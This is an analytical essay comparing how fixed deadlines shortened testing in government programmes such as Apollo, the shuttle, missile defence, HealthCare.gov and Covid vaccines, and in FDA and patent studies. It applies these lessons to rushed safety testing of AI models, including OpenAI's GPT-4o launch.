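Estimates of what a short AI test misses depend heavily on assumptions. Older government programmes show more directly what happens to testing when a date is fixed. In the six programmes below, the US government announced a capability and a date or rate for it. For most of them, auditors or accident investigators later read the internal schedules and interviewed staff, and their reports show which tests managers cut, merged or kept.

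### Apollo

In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon and returning them safely before the end of the decade. The rocket for the job was the three-stage Saturn V. Wernher von Braun's engineers at NASA preferred to test such rockets one stage at a time. A forum post, *Original Apollo Saturn V Test Program*, describes a plan to qualify the stages in succession over three launches, run more tests, and fly the first crew on the seventh rocket.

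George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight office, decided to fly "all-up" instead. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told NASA's centres that even the first Saturn V should have all its stages working and carry a complete spacecraft. NASA also cancelled the crewed flights of an earlier rocket, the Saturn I, and the last six of its 16 vehicles, according to the NASA history *Moonport*.

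All-up testing combined tests that engineers would otherwise have run separately. If a rocket with one working stage and two dummies fails, the fault is fairly easy to trace. An all-up flight can test everything at once, but if the first stage explodes, engineers learn nothing about the other two.

In Air & Space's *A&S Interview*, Mueller recalled that von Braun's team tried to persuade a senior NASA official that all-up testing was foolish. Ernst Stuhlinger, one of the team's engineers, said Mueller convinced them "not with a technical argument but with a psychological argument", the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. The schedule clearly influenced the decision, but Mueller also had a precedent in the Air Force's earlier use of all-up testing on its Minuteman missile.

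Mueller's memo protected the remaining tests by requiring two successful flights before a crewed one and by putting a lot of spare time in the schedule. Each Saturn V and its spacecraft were due at the launch site six to eight months before the official launch date, so that flights could take place early if all went well. The official schedule had the first crew flying on the seventh Saturn V in April 1968, and the fifteenth rocket launching in August 1969.

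NASA needed that time because a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal in January 1967 killed three astronauts, and NASA did not launch a crew until October 1968. The review board could not identify the exact source of ignition, but it blamed conditions in the spacecraft, including pressurised pure oxygen, flammable materials, vulnerable wiring and a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. All-up flight testing did not cause the fire. NASA redesigned the spacecraft during the halt and continued uncrewed flights, including the first Saturn V flight in November 1967, ten months later than Mueller had planned.

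NASA applied the two-flight rule loosely. On the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, the rocket vibrated severely and two engines shut down early. Engineers tested fixes for these faults on the ground. The third Saturn V carried the crew of Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. Mueller told Air & Space that he had spent about four months that summer examining the plan.

Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, on the sixth Saturn V flight and five months before the programme's deadline. A NASA history quoted by The Independent concluded that the landing "could not have taken place as early as 1969" without all-up testing. Apollo shows that a deadline can change a test plan drastically without ruining the programme. It doesn't show how much of the success was luck, since one bad flight in 1967 or 1968 could have made the decision to use all-up testing look reckless.

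### Missile defence

In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding a missile defence system in 2004, and the Pentagon chose September as the start date. The main part of the system would launch interceptors from Alaska and California to hit incoming warheads in space.

Two years earlier, the Pentagon's test director had concluded that the results justified further development but not deployment. The plan then was to carry out 19 integrated flight tests, in which an interceptor tries to hit a mock warhead, by the end of fiscal year 2005. By December 2003, the number planned had fallen to 12, according to *Missile Defense* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Missile Defense Agency had cancelled three tests and turned a fourth into tests of the booster alone. It had also dropped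 a separate phase of operational testing by the military services.

Eight of the 12 tests had already taken place, under much the same conditions the test director had criticised. Only two tests under better conditions would take place before September 2004. No component of the system had flown in the form the agency planned to deploy.

Some of these cuts had causes other than the date. The agency had considered four intercept attempts a year and settled on three because of limited funding and overlapping test objectives. But late boosters tightened the remaining schedule. In a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the test director wrote that the delays had "put tremendous pressure on the test schedule".

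Two years later, GAO was more definite about the cause, finding in *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) that "time pressures" had led the agency to abandon its usual order of work. The agency was on the third of eight planned steps when the president gave his order. To meet the date, it then developed the technology and designed, tested and produced the system all at the same time. Officials told the auditors that they had stopped paying enough attention to quality control weaknesses they had known about for some time.

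The agency put the first interceptors in their silos sooner than it originally planned. But in fiscal year 2005, it attempted two intercept tests, and the interceptor failed to launch in both. Investigators traced one failure to a corroded part and an outdated component in the silo, problems that the agency's own safety staff said simple checks would have caught. Officials later recommended replacing questionable parts in the first nine interceptors. GAO found that the first complete test of even one type of engagement came in fiscal year 2006, after the system was in the field.

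The early date may have saved less time than it seemed to. In March 2005, about six months after the September target, GAO described the Pentagon as only "on the verge" of activating the system.

The best evidence that the date mattered comes from two other programmes at the same agency. The airborne laser and a newer interceptor had no fielding date in this period, and both kept to the step-by-step approach. The comparison is imperfect because their technologies were less mature, which may be why nobody ordered the agency to field them.

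In the 1990s, the Pentagon pushed to field THAAD, a system against shorter-range missiles, by an early date. Eight of its first nine flight tests revealed problems, which expert reviewers partly blamed on inadequate ground testing and poor planning. The programme manager then switched to a step-by-step approach, and later tests succeeded. Some of that improvement would probably have come with experience anyway.

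The law requires the test director to report to Congress before a major weapon goes beyond low-rate production. GAO noted that no report was due on the interceptors because the agency had fielded them without formally making a production decision. When GAO recommended independent, realistic tests of each version before fielding, the Pentagon replied that the rules did not require formal operational testing until full-rate production.

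### The space shuttle before Challenger

The shuttle programme had a target flight rate rather than a single date. In 1985, NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine that year and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that NASA had not provided enough resources for such a schedule and probably could not have flown all 15.

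The schedule mainly cut into the time for training, maintenance and the study of data from earlier flights. NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that somebody would soon have had to insist on delaying a launch because the crew wasn't trained. Some staff at Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. To keep flights going, technicians took 45 of the roughly 300 parts required for Challenger's last mission from other shuttles.

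NASA held a formal review of Challenger's readiness while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found erosion of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between booster segments. The finding came too late for the formal review process, but it was available for a lower-level review the day before Challenger's launch. On 28 January 1986, a joint in one of Challenger's boosters failed and the crew of seven died.

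An earlier inspection might not have saved the Challenger crew. NASA had already seen O-ring erosion on several flights and kept flying. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident pointed out in its chapter on NASA's safety staff that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

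The commission found that the flight rate had stretched the system to its limit, and that when flights came in rapid succession, there was no guarantee that a critical problem would be resolved before the next launch. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch that day. Its finding on pressure is therefore narrower than popular accounts of the accident suggest.

After the accident, NASA estimated in *Implementation of the Recommendations* that it could fly at most 14 times a year, even with a replacement shuttle and better facilities, far below the target of 24. The report also quotes an outside estimate of eight to ten flights a year for a fleet of three.

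### The space station date before Columbia

In 2001, NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the date was realistic when managers approved it, and they assumed they could move it if necessary. But the station was late and over budget, and NASA wanted to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. Headquarters sent staff a screensaver that counted down to the date.

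Delays in 2002 gradually used up the spare time in the schedule. By late summer, NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Managers reduced the testing of station hardware at Kennedy Space Center, had staff do more tasks at the same time and cut back structural inspections of the shuttles. They also skipped or deferred some tests they had previously required. By December, no spare time remained. The programme itself estimated that Node 2 would launch one to two months late, but the official target didn't change.

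During a launch in October 2002, a large piece of insulating foam broke off a space shuttle's fuel tank and hit a booster. NASA had classified every earlier known foam loss from that part of the tank as an "anomaly", which engineers were supposed to resolve before the next flight. This time, managers called it an "action" and set a due date after the next launch. They later postponed the due date until after Columbia's mission. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's wing. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

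The board concluded that the commitment to the February date had influenced many decisions and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. The board was right to be cautious about the foam strikes, because NASA had become used to foam damage over two decades, long before anyone chose the date. The reduced tests of station hardware had nothing to do with foam, and Columbia was not flying to the station. The evidence that the date reduced testing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it caused the accident.

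Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while workers all reported a lot of it (quoted in Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board found that the evidence supported the workers. Because answers about pressure can depend so much on who is asked, someone investigating an AI launch should speak to the people who ran the tests as well as those who approved the release.

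### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 required new health insurance marketplaces to be working by 1 January 2014. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible for the federal website, chose to start enrolment on 1 October 2013.

Policy work took much longer than expected, and CMS kept changing the requirements during 2013, which left less time to build the site. Contractors later told Congress that end-to-end testing began only in the last two weeks before the site opened, and that they would have liked months for it. This kind of test sends an imaginary customer's application through all the connected systems, so it can reveal faults that separate tests of each part would miss.

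CMS had not fully tested the systems by the launch, according to GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015). Some test documents did not state what counted as a pass. Staff and contractors had found errors in the code but had not adequately corrected them. The site suffered outages and malfunctions when it opened, and CMS needed about two months to get it working well enough for large numbers of customers.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for CMS's parent department, interviewed 86 people about what had gone wrong. It found that CMS had never seriously considered a delay, but it called the lack of clear leadership the most critical problem. This weakens the case for blaming the deadline alone. Still, if CMS had been willing to move the date, slow policy work could have delayed the opening instead of taking time from testing.

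For the next enrolment period, CMS instead cut the list of planned features, tested extensively and postponed features that weren't ready. Enrolment still opened in November 2014. This shows that an organisation can meet a date by delivering less, although it isn't a fair comparison with 2013 because CMS had better management by then and a working site to build on.

### Covid-19 vaccines

In May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to make Covid-19 vaccines available by January 2021. Companies normally wait for the results of one stage of development before paying for the next, but this time they overlapped the stages. Large trials began in July while researchers were still following volunteers from earlier trials, and manufacturers produced doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been wasted. The government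 accepted much of that financial risk, which saved time without making the main trials smaller.

President Trump suggested several times that a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November. In early October, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance that companies seeking emergency authorisation would need a median of at least two months of follow-up after the final dose, meaning that researchers had watched at least half the participants for that long. The FDA chose this period because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The White House had held up the guidance for about two weeks, and Trump called it a political attack, but the FDA kept the requirement.

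Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had enough safety data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Delivery fell short of its targets instead. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

The requirement may have stayed in place partly because it caused little delay. Infections rose sharply that autumn, so the trials quickly produced enough cases to show that the vaccines worked, and Pfizer applied only 11 days after announcing its results. A rule that delayed vaccines by six months would have faced much more opposition.

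Trials with two months of follow-up could also miss rare side effects. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in the main trial. A side effect that none of them had could still affect up to about one person in 7,000, by the same 3/n rule that applies to AI tests without a failure. Doctors did not recognise one rare side effect, a heart inflammation mostly in young men, until 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccines.

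### What protected the tests

The programmes differed in how much spare time they had, who could stop them and whether they needed particular evidence before going ahead.

| Programme | Spare time | Authority to stop | Fixed evidence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Months before each official launch date | NASA's leaders, who halted crewed flights after the fire | Two successful flights before a crew, loosely applied |
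| Missile defence | Very little after the 2002 order | The agency and the Pentagon; the independent test director had no veto | A report before higher production, which fielding did not trigger |
| Shuttle before Challenger | Too little to study one flight before the next | NASA managers, with safety staff absent from a key discussion | No list of inspections to complete before the next launch |
| Shuttle before Columbia | None by December 2002 | NASA managers, who were judged on the schedule | Resolve anomalies before flying, avoided by using another label |
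| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | None by the final months | CMS leaders, but nobody clearly led the project | Some tests had no pass criteria |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Delivery targets could slip | The FDA, which was independent of the companies | A median of two months of follow-up |

Spare time in the schedule helped Apollo recover from the Apollo 1 fire, but it is easy to use up. NASA's 2004 deadline for the space station was reasonable at first but became unreasonable after a series of small delays. Having the authority to stop doesn't ensure safety either. NASA's managers could have postponed Challenger's launch, but they didn't think the evidence justified it.

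A fixed evidence requirement seems to work best when someone outside the programme enforces it. The FDA could wait without proving that a vaccine was dangerous, because the company had to supply the data first. Before both shuttle accidents, by contrast, worried engineers at NASA had to make the case for stopping.

The wording of a requirement also matters, because an agency can avoid one that depends on a label or a formal decision. NASA avoided its rule on anomalies by calling the foam loss an "action", and the Missile Defense Agency fielded a weapon without formally deciding to produce it. An AI company could similarly call a release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro when it postponed the model card. A minimum testing period would have the same weakness if it applied only to what the developer called a full release.

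Six programmes are too few to show which of the three protections matters most. The protections also tend to occur together, since an organisation that leaves spare time in its schedule is probably more willing to stop.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Four of the six programmes are well known largely because something went wrong. Investigators write long reports about accidents but rarely about rushed projects that turn out fine, which can make schedule pressure look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 programmes are under heavy schedule pressure and that pressure has no effect on failure. If five programmes fail, about four will have been under pressure, and investigators will find plenty of evidence of it. Statistical studies of drug-approval deadlines are less vulnerable to this problem because they include decisions that nobody had a reason to investigate.

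Investigators also judge decisions already knowing the outcome. Before Columbia was lost, a deferred test might have looked like sensible planning. THAAD's later success and the parts of missile defence without a fielding date are therefore more useful evidence, because they allow a comparison within one programme or agency.

Most of the government dates had the backing of a president or a law, and moving one could have cost an agency its funding or embarrassed a government. AI companies, by contrast, usually set their own dates and often miss them without much consequence, as Musk has with Grok. They may also feel more pressure from competitors than from any announced date, a pressure HealthCare.gov did not face.

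Testing an AI model is also much cheaper than launching a rocket. The Missile Defense Agency could afford about three intercept attempts a year, whereas an AI evaluator can do hundreds of test runs in a day. Developers can also release a model to a few users first and repair some faults afterwards, as CMS did with its website. Short testing before release is therefore less serious for ordinary faults, but it remains serious if the model helps someone build a weapon before it is repaired, or if anyone can download its weights.

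Most importantly, AI testers often don't know what would count as enough evidence. Engineers could see whether a rocket reached orbit, and vaccine researchers could count infections in two groups. The FDA could defend requiring two months of follow-up because doctors had decades of experience with when side effects appear. Nobody has comparable data on how long a dangerous ability or a hidden tendency takes to show up in a new model. AI regulators could be given the same authority to refuse approval as the FDA, but they would have much less basis for deciding how long testing should last.

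## Evidence from statistical studies of deadlines

Statistical studies of deadlines compare the outcomes of many similar decisions, some made under more time pressure than others, whereas accident investigations work backward from a failure to its causes. The strongest statistical studies cover drug approvals and patent applications. Software projects are more like AI development, but there is less evidence on how deadlines affect their quality.

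### Drug approvals before a legal deadline

Until 1992, the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff, in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to review nine out of ten applications within six months for priority drugs and within 12 months for the rest. After 1997, the 12-month deadline fell to ten months. If the FDA missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

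*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) estimated how the deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. The table gives some of the results for non-priority drugs. Each figure is the likelihood, relative to a common baseline, that the FDA would approve a drug in that month if it had not already done so.

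| Deadline when the company applied | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 0.40 | 11.70 | 1.50 |
| 10 months | 7.77 | 3.80 | 1.79 |

Approvals peaked in month 12 when that was the deadline. When the deadline moved to month 10, the peak moved too, although the drop straight afterwards was too small to be statistically significant. If the peak had only reflected how long a review naturally takes, it would not have moved when the law changed.

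A last-minute approval does no harm if the review was thorough. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with other drugs approved since the deadlines began, and counted how many in each group later had a severe safety problem. They counted a drug if the FDA added a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons.

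The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published a correction that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original rates as 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others, and the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's list had missed many too. The corrected rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few classification errors can change the ratio a great deal.

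In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues analysed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and the number of existing drugs for the disease. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

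The main weakness is that the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve near the deadline. A drug with ambiguous trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches, and it may also be more dangerous. Deadlines would then look harmful even if they did not make reviewers less careful.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covers 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the FDA's review deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days. Shorter reviews therefore did not always go with more safety problems, probably because the FDA approves straightforward drugs quickly and spends longer on doubtful ones.

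Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this objection by matching each near-deadline drug to similar drugs. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after equally long reviews before the deadlines existed, and the results were in the same direction. This second comparison addresses the objection more directly, though medicine and drug monitoring had changed between the two periods.

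In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study after correcting what they considered clear errors in the data and adding variables they thought it should have included. They found that the link between time constraints and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply to the first study, so he had an interest in the outcome, as Carpenter did. The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made those drugs less safe.

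If deadlines did reduce safety, the damage may have come from the last steps of the review, when the FDA usually settles the label, including the warnings and which patients should not take the drug. A drug can be worth approving and still harm people because its label omits a dangerous interaction. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, staff described a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees about a drug once the deadlines were in force.

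### Drug approvals before the holidays

The FDA could lose money by missing its legal deadlines. Most announced AI dates carry no such penalty, so a study of informal deadlines is closer to the AI case. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.6% of approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. As far as the researchers knew, none of the agencies was formally judged on its output for the calendar year. The researchers think approvals rise in December because reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

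The pattern around holidays supports this. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. It is hard to think of a medical reason for that.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The excess was larger when regulators had left an unusually large share of the year's approvals until December. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies timed risky applications to reach reviewers when they were busiest. They found more reports for drugs actually approved in December, but not for drugs that were due for a decision that month, judging by their application dates.

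Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure of safety, because widely used drugs collect more of them and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. The researchers could adjust for each drug's usage only in the United States, where the December result still held. Their estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year is much less certain, because it assumes that the share of extra reports involving a death represents deaths caused by the rush.

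### Patent examiners with less time

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) has the most convincing design of the studies here. The US Patent Office gives each examiner a set number of hours per application, and the allowance shrinks by 10 to 15% with each promotion. Between the lowest and highest grades studied, it falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and from 19.7 to 10.2 in compound tools, one of the simplest.

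The researchers followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided by 2012. Because they compared each examiner with their own record at an earlier grade, differences in ability or strictness between examiners could not explain the result. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so newly promoted examiners were not simply getting better inventions.

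As patent examiners rose from the lowest grade to the highest, their time per application fell by about half, and the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The 10-point estimate adjusts for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer rejections for obviousness. These rejections take the most work, because the examiner has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. An examiner who runs out of time before finding all of them may have no grounds for refusal. The law presumes that an application is valid, so the examiner must then grant the patent.

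A higher grant rate could also mean experienced examiners had become better at recognising good applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. After their promotions, examiners granted more applications that the foreign offices rejected. This is good evidence that the extra patents were weaker, although a foreign rejection doesn't prove a US patent is invalid.

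The study's main weakness is that promotions change more than the time examiners have. At the top grades, examiners gain the right to approve applications without a colleague's signature, and less supervision could also raise the grant rate. But the rate had already risen by 3.8 points at the first promotion in the study, which brought no such right.

### Pressure on software developers

A software developer can often meet a deadline by cutting quality in ways that nobody will notice for months. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School analysed this temptation mathematically in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). In his model, developers care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will harm their careers. Their colleagues' choices also affect the pressure they face. If one developer skips the error checks and finishes on Friday, a careful developer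 who finishes on Tuesday looks slow to a manager who may never learn that the checks were skipped.

Managers often respond by adding extra time to each deadline, but Austin showed that this doesn't always protect quality. Extra time helps a developer whose task is slightly late, but one whose task is much harder than expected may still take a shortcut. In the model, very tight deadlines can also protect quality, as the title of INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) suggests. When nearly everyone misses a deadline, missing it is less embarrassing, so developers have less reason to cut corners, provided managers really do forgive late work. Austin's paper is a theory of incentives and doesn't measure how often developers behave this way.

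Other researchers have looked for a level of pressure that helps. DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development* describes one theory behind this search, the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that performance improves with stimulation up to a point and then declines. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, found a U-shaped relationship in data from software projects, which took the most time and work when time pressure was very low or very high, and the least when it was moderate.

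The curve describes only how long projects took and how much effort they needed. Time pressure had no significant effect on software quality, so the data don't show that moderate pressure improved it. In a later study, *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, Nan and Harter (2009) predicted U-shaped curves for both budget and schedule pressure, but found a significant one only for budget pressure.

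How often deadlines recur may also matter. In *Under Pressure*, a simulation of teams working in repeated cycles, quality, cost and speed were best with cycles of two to three months. With monthly cycles, the pressure on the team fluctuated more sharply and results got worse. The same happened with very long cycles. These lengths depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are not a recommended interval between AI releases. But the simulation suggests that frequent launches could damage a company's work even if each deadline looked reasonable on its own.

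### Why these designs are stronger than accident reports

The drug and patent studies include the rushed decisions that turned out well. They also use changes in time pressure that had little to do with the quality of the applications under review. Congress moved the deadline for every non-priority drug application at once, and the promotions that changed patent examiners' time pressure didn't improve the applications they reviewed. NASA's managers, by contrast, cut tests when the space station was already late and over budget, so the effect of the date is harder to separate from the effects of the programme's other problems.

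Accident reports are still better at showing how deadline pressure worked. The Columbia investigators could identify which inspections managers had cut and what staff said about the cuts. In the drug studies, the rushed labels and missing committee meetings are a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

### What carries over to AI testing

The patent study is the most useful for AI because it measures the effect of working time itself. It suggests that people with less time drop the most laborious checks first and then tend to err by approving. An AI launch may work similarly. If a company releases a model unless testers find a serious problem, a tester who runs out of time before finding one has in effect approved the release. Under the FDA's follow-up rule for Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, an unfinished trial kept the vaccine off the market.

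Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline and the penalty comes quickly, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. AI companies face a similar imbalance. A company that postpones a launch will probably face questions the same day, but if it launches with a flaw that another week of testing would have revealed, outsiders may never learn that the extra week would have helped.

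However, Congress set the FDA's deadlines, and the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews. An AI company can move its own date more easily, but it also earns money from the release and employs most of the testers, so the pressure on them could be weaker or stronger than on FDA reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it. By that definition, OpenAI's goal of a research intern by September 2026 was hardly a deadline. Such dates may still matter, since regulators seem to have rushed the December approvals to meet a date that carried no formal penalty.

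A deadline may also keep testers focused, as a company might argue, because a test with no end date can drift. But the U-shaped result is about speed and effort, so it doesn't show that testers under moderate pressure find as many problems. In the discovery-rate model, pressure helps only if it speeds up the search enough to make up for the lost days.

None of the ratios should be applied to AI models. To estimate how much more likely a model released just before an announced date is to have a serious flaw, researchers would need many releases and a consistent record of serious problems found after release, as the FDA has for drugs. If 15% of rushed models and 5% of the others later had a serious problem, as in the corrected drug data, researchers would need about 140 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the number of frontier models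 with published testing dates.

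## Deciding whether the deadline was the cause

There are far too few AI releases for a study like those of drug approvals, so a reader has to judge the cause of a short test one release at a time. The deadline was the cause if testers would have had more time with a later date, or with one the company was willing to move. Showing that a model had a launch date and that its testers had only a week isn't enough to establish this, because almost every model has a launch date of some kind.

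### Four checks

Nobody can repeat a launch with a different date, but four checks give indirect evidence. They work for any date a company treats as fixed, including one it never announces.

1. **Did the date come before the test plan?** If managers choose 1 June and then ask testers what they can do by then, the date shaped the plan. If testers ask for three weeks and managers count forward from the end of training, the plan shaped the date. This check is weak on its own, since a plan built around a date may still allow enough time.
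2. **Did the plan shrink as the date neared?** Suppose a plan written in March lists ten tests over 20 days. Training then overruns by ten days, the launch date stays the same, and the April version of the plan lists six tests. That is good evidence of a deadline effect, unless testers had another reason to drop the other four, such as models already scoring close to 100% on them.
3. **Did similar releases without a fixed date get more testing?** The releases have to be similar in more than name. A company may spend 20 days testing the first model of a new generation and eight days on a small update, even if neither has a fixed date.
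4. **Did the date move when testers asked?** This is the most informative check, because it shows what the company did when the date and the testing came into conflict. If nobody asked, there is no answer either way, and staff who expect a refusal may not bother to ask.

Emails and dated versions of the test plan would settle most questions about whether the deadline shortened the testing, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders usually have to combine what staff told reporters with what the developer published, and these accounts often describe different parts of the testing.

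### Rival explanations

The effect of a deadline is hard to separate from the effect of competition, because the company may have chosen the date out of fear of a rival's launch. If so, removing the deadline would help only if the company didn't immediately set another one for the same reason.

Smaller improvements between models can also justify shorter tests. METR gave this kind of reason for being less worried about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it could access for ten days. The explanation is more believable if the company wrote its rule for lighter testing before it knew the schedule, and if the new model's scores are close to the old one's.

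Automation may also let testers find as much in fewer days, as OpenAI argued when the *Financial Times* reported on o3's short tests.

Finally, there may be too few evaluators. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, the same number of people may still be doing the work.

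One way to tell whether testers lacked time or staff is to ask what they would have done if the launch had moved back by two weeks. Testers who describe a particular experiment probably lacked time, while those who would have spent the two weeks on another company's model probably lacked staff.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. Accounts of its testing seem to contradict each other. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post*, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests for catastrophic risks. The team had one week, and OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch for May. But OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, describes red teaming by more than 100 outsiders from early March to late June.

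Both accounts can be true, because they are mostly about different tests. The outside red teamers focused on risks from the model's new ability to hold spoken conversations. Ten of them started with early checkpoints, and by the last phase 65 were using the voice feature in OpenAI's iPhone app. Staff complained about the week of testing under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company was applying to a major new model for the first time. Most of those tests covered text and images, and OpenAI mentions a "final sweep" of them before the launch.

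The dates fit this reading. Red teaming continued for about six weeks after 13 May, and OpenAI told the *Post* that it had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work. So the voice feature had months of testing before its release, while the final tests for catastrophic risks on the version launched in May took about a week. Quoting only the system card's dates would greatly overstate the length of those final tests.

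Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, report a slightly longer period, citing a source who said teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. The two reports may count the same period differently, or the nine days may include other safety tests. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously to the *Post*, confirmed the single week and admitted the timing was "squeezed", but said there was enough time to complete the tests.

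**The date came before the final test plan.** OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before it began testing the model. The preparedness team member realised in April that time would be tight and agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team did practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. These were sensible ways to prepare for a short test, but they also show that staff were planning around a fixed date.

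**It is less clear whether the plan shrank.** The *Post* reports that testers compressed the evaluations into a week despite complaints from employees, but it doesn't describe an earlier plan to compare with the final one. The preparedness team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse the results, so some of the lost time was review time. Kahn and colleagues report that staff had not entirely finished or verified the testing by the launch, although their preliminary view was that the model was safe.

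**Earlier launches give some evidence that the deadline was the cause.** Murati had sometimes delayed launches when safety teams wanted more time, even when the commercial teams objected. The months of outside testing before GPT-4's release are a misleading comparison, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes work that resembles GPT-4o's red teaming more than its Preparedness tests.

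This time, safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, but she told them that the timing could not change, and the date did not move. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it includes a request, a refusal and a reason.

OpenAI's sources told *Fortune* that the company chose 13 May to take attention away from the announcements at Google's developer conference, which was due to open the next day. Competition therefore explains the choice of date, and the testers couldn't have another week because that date was fixed.

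Another reasonable explanation is that GPT-4o needed less testing because it was a smaller advance. OpenAI says it only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and staff expected it to pass the tests. This could justify lighter testing of its text abilities, but it doesn't explain why testers asked for more time and didn't get it.

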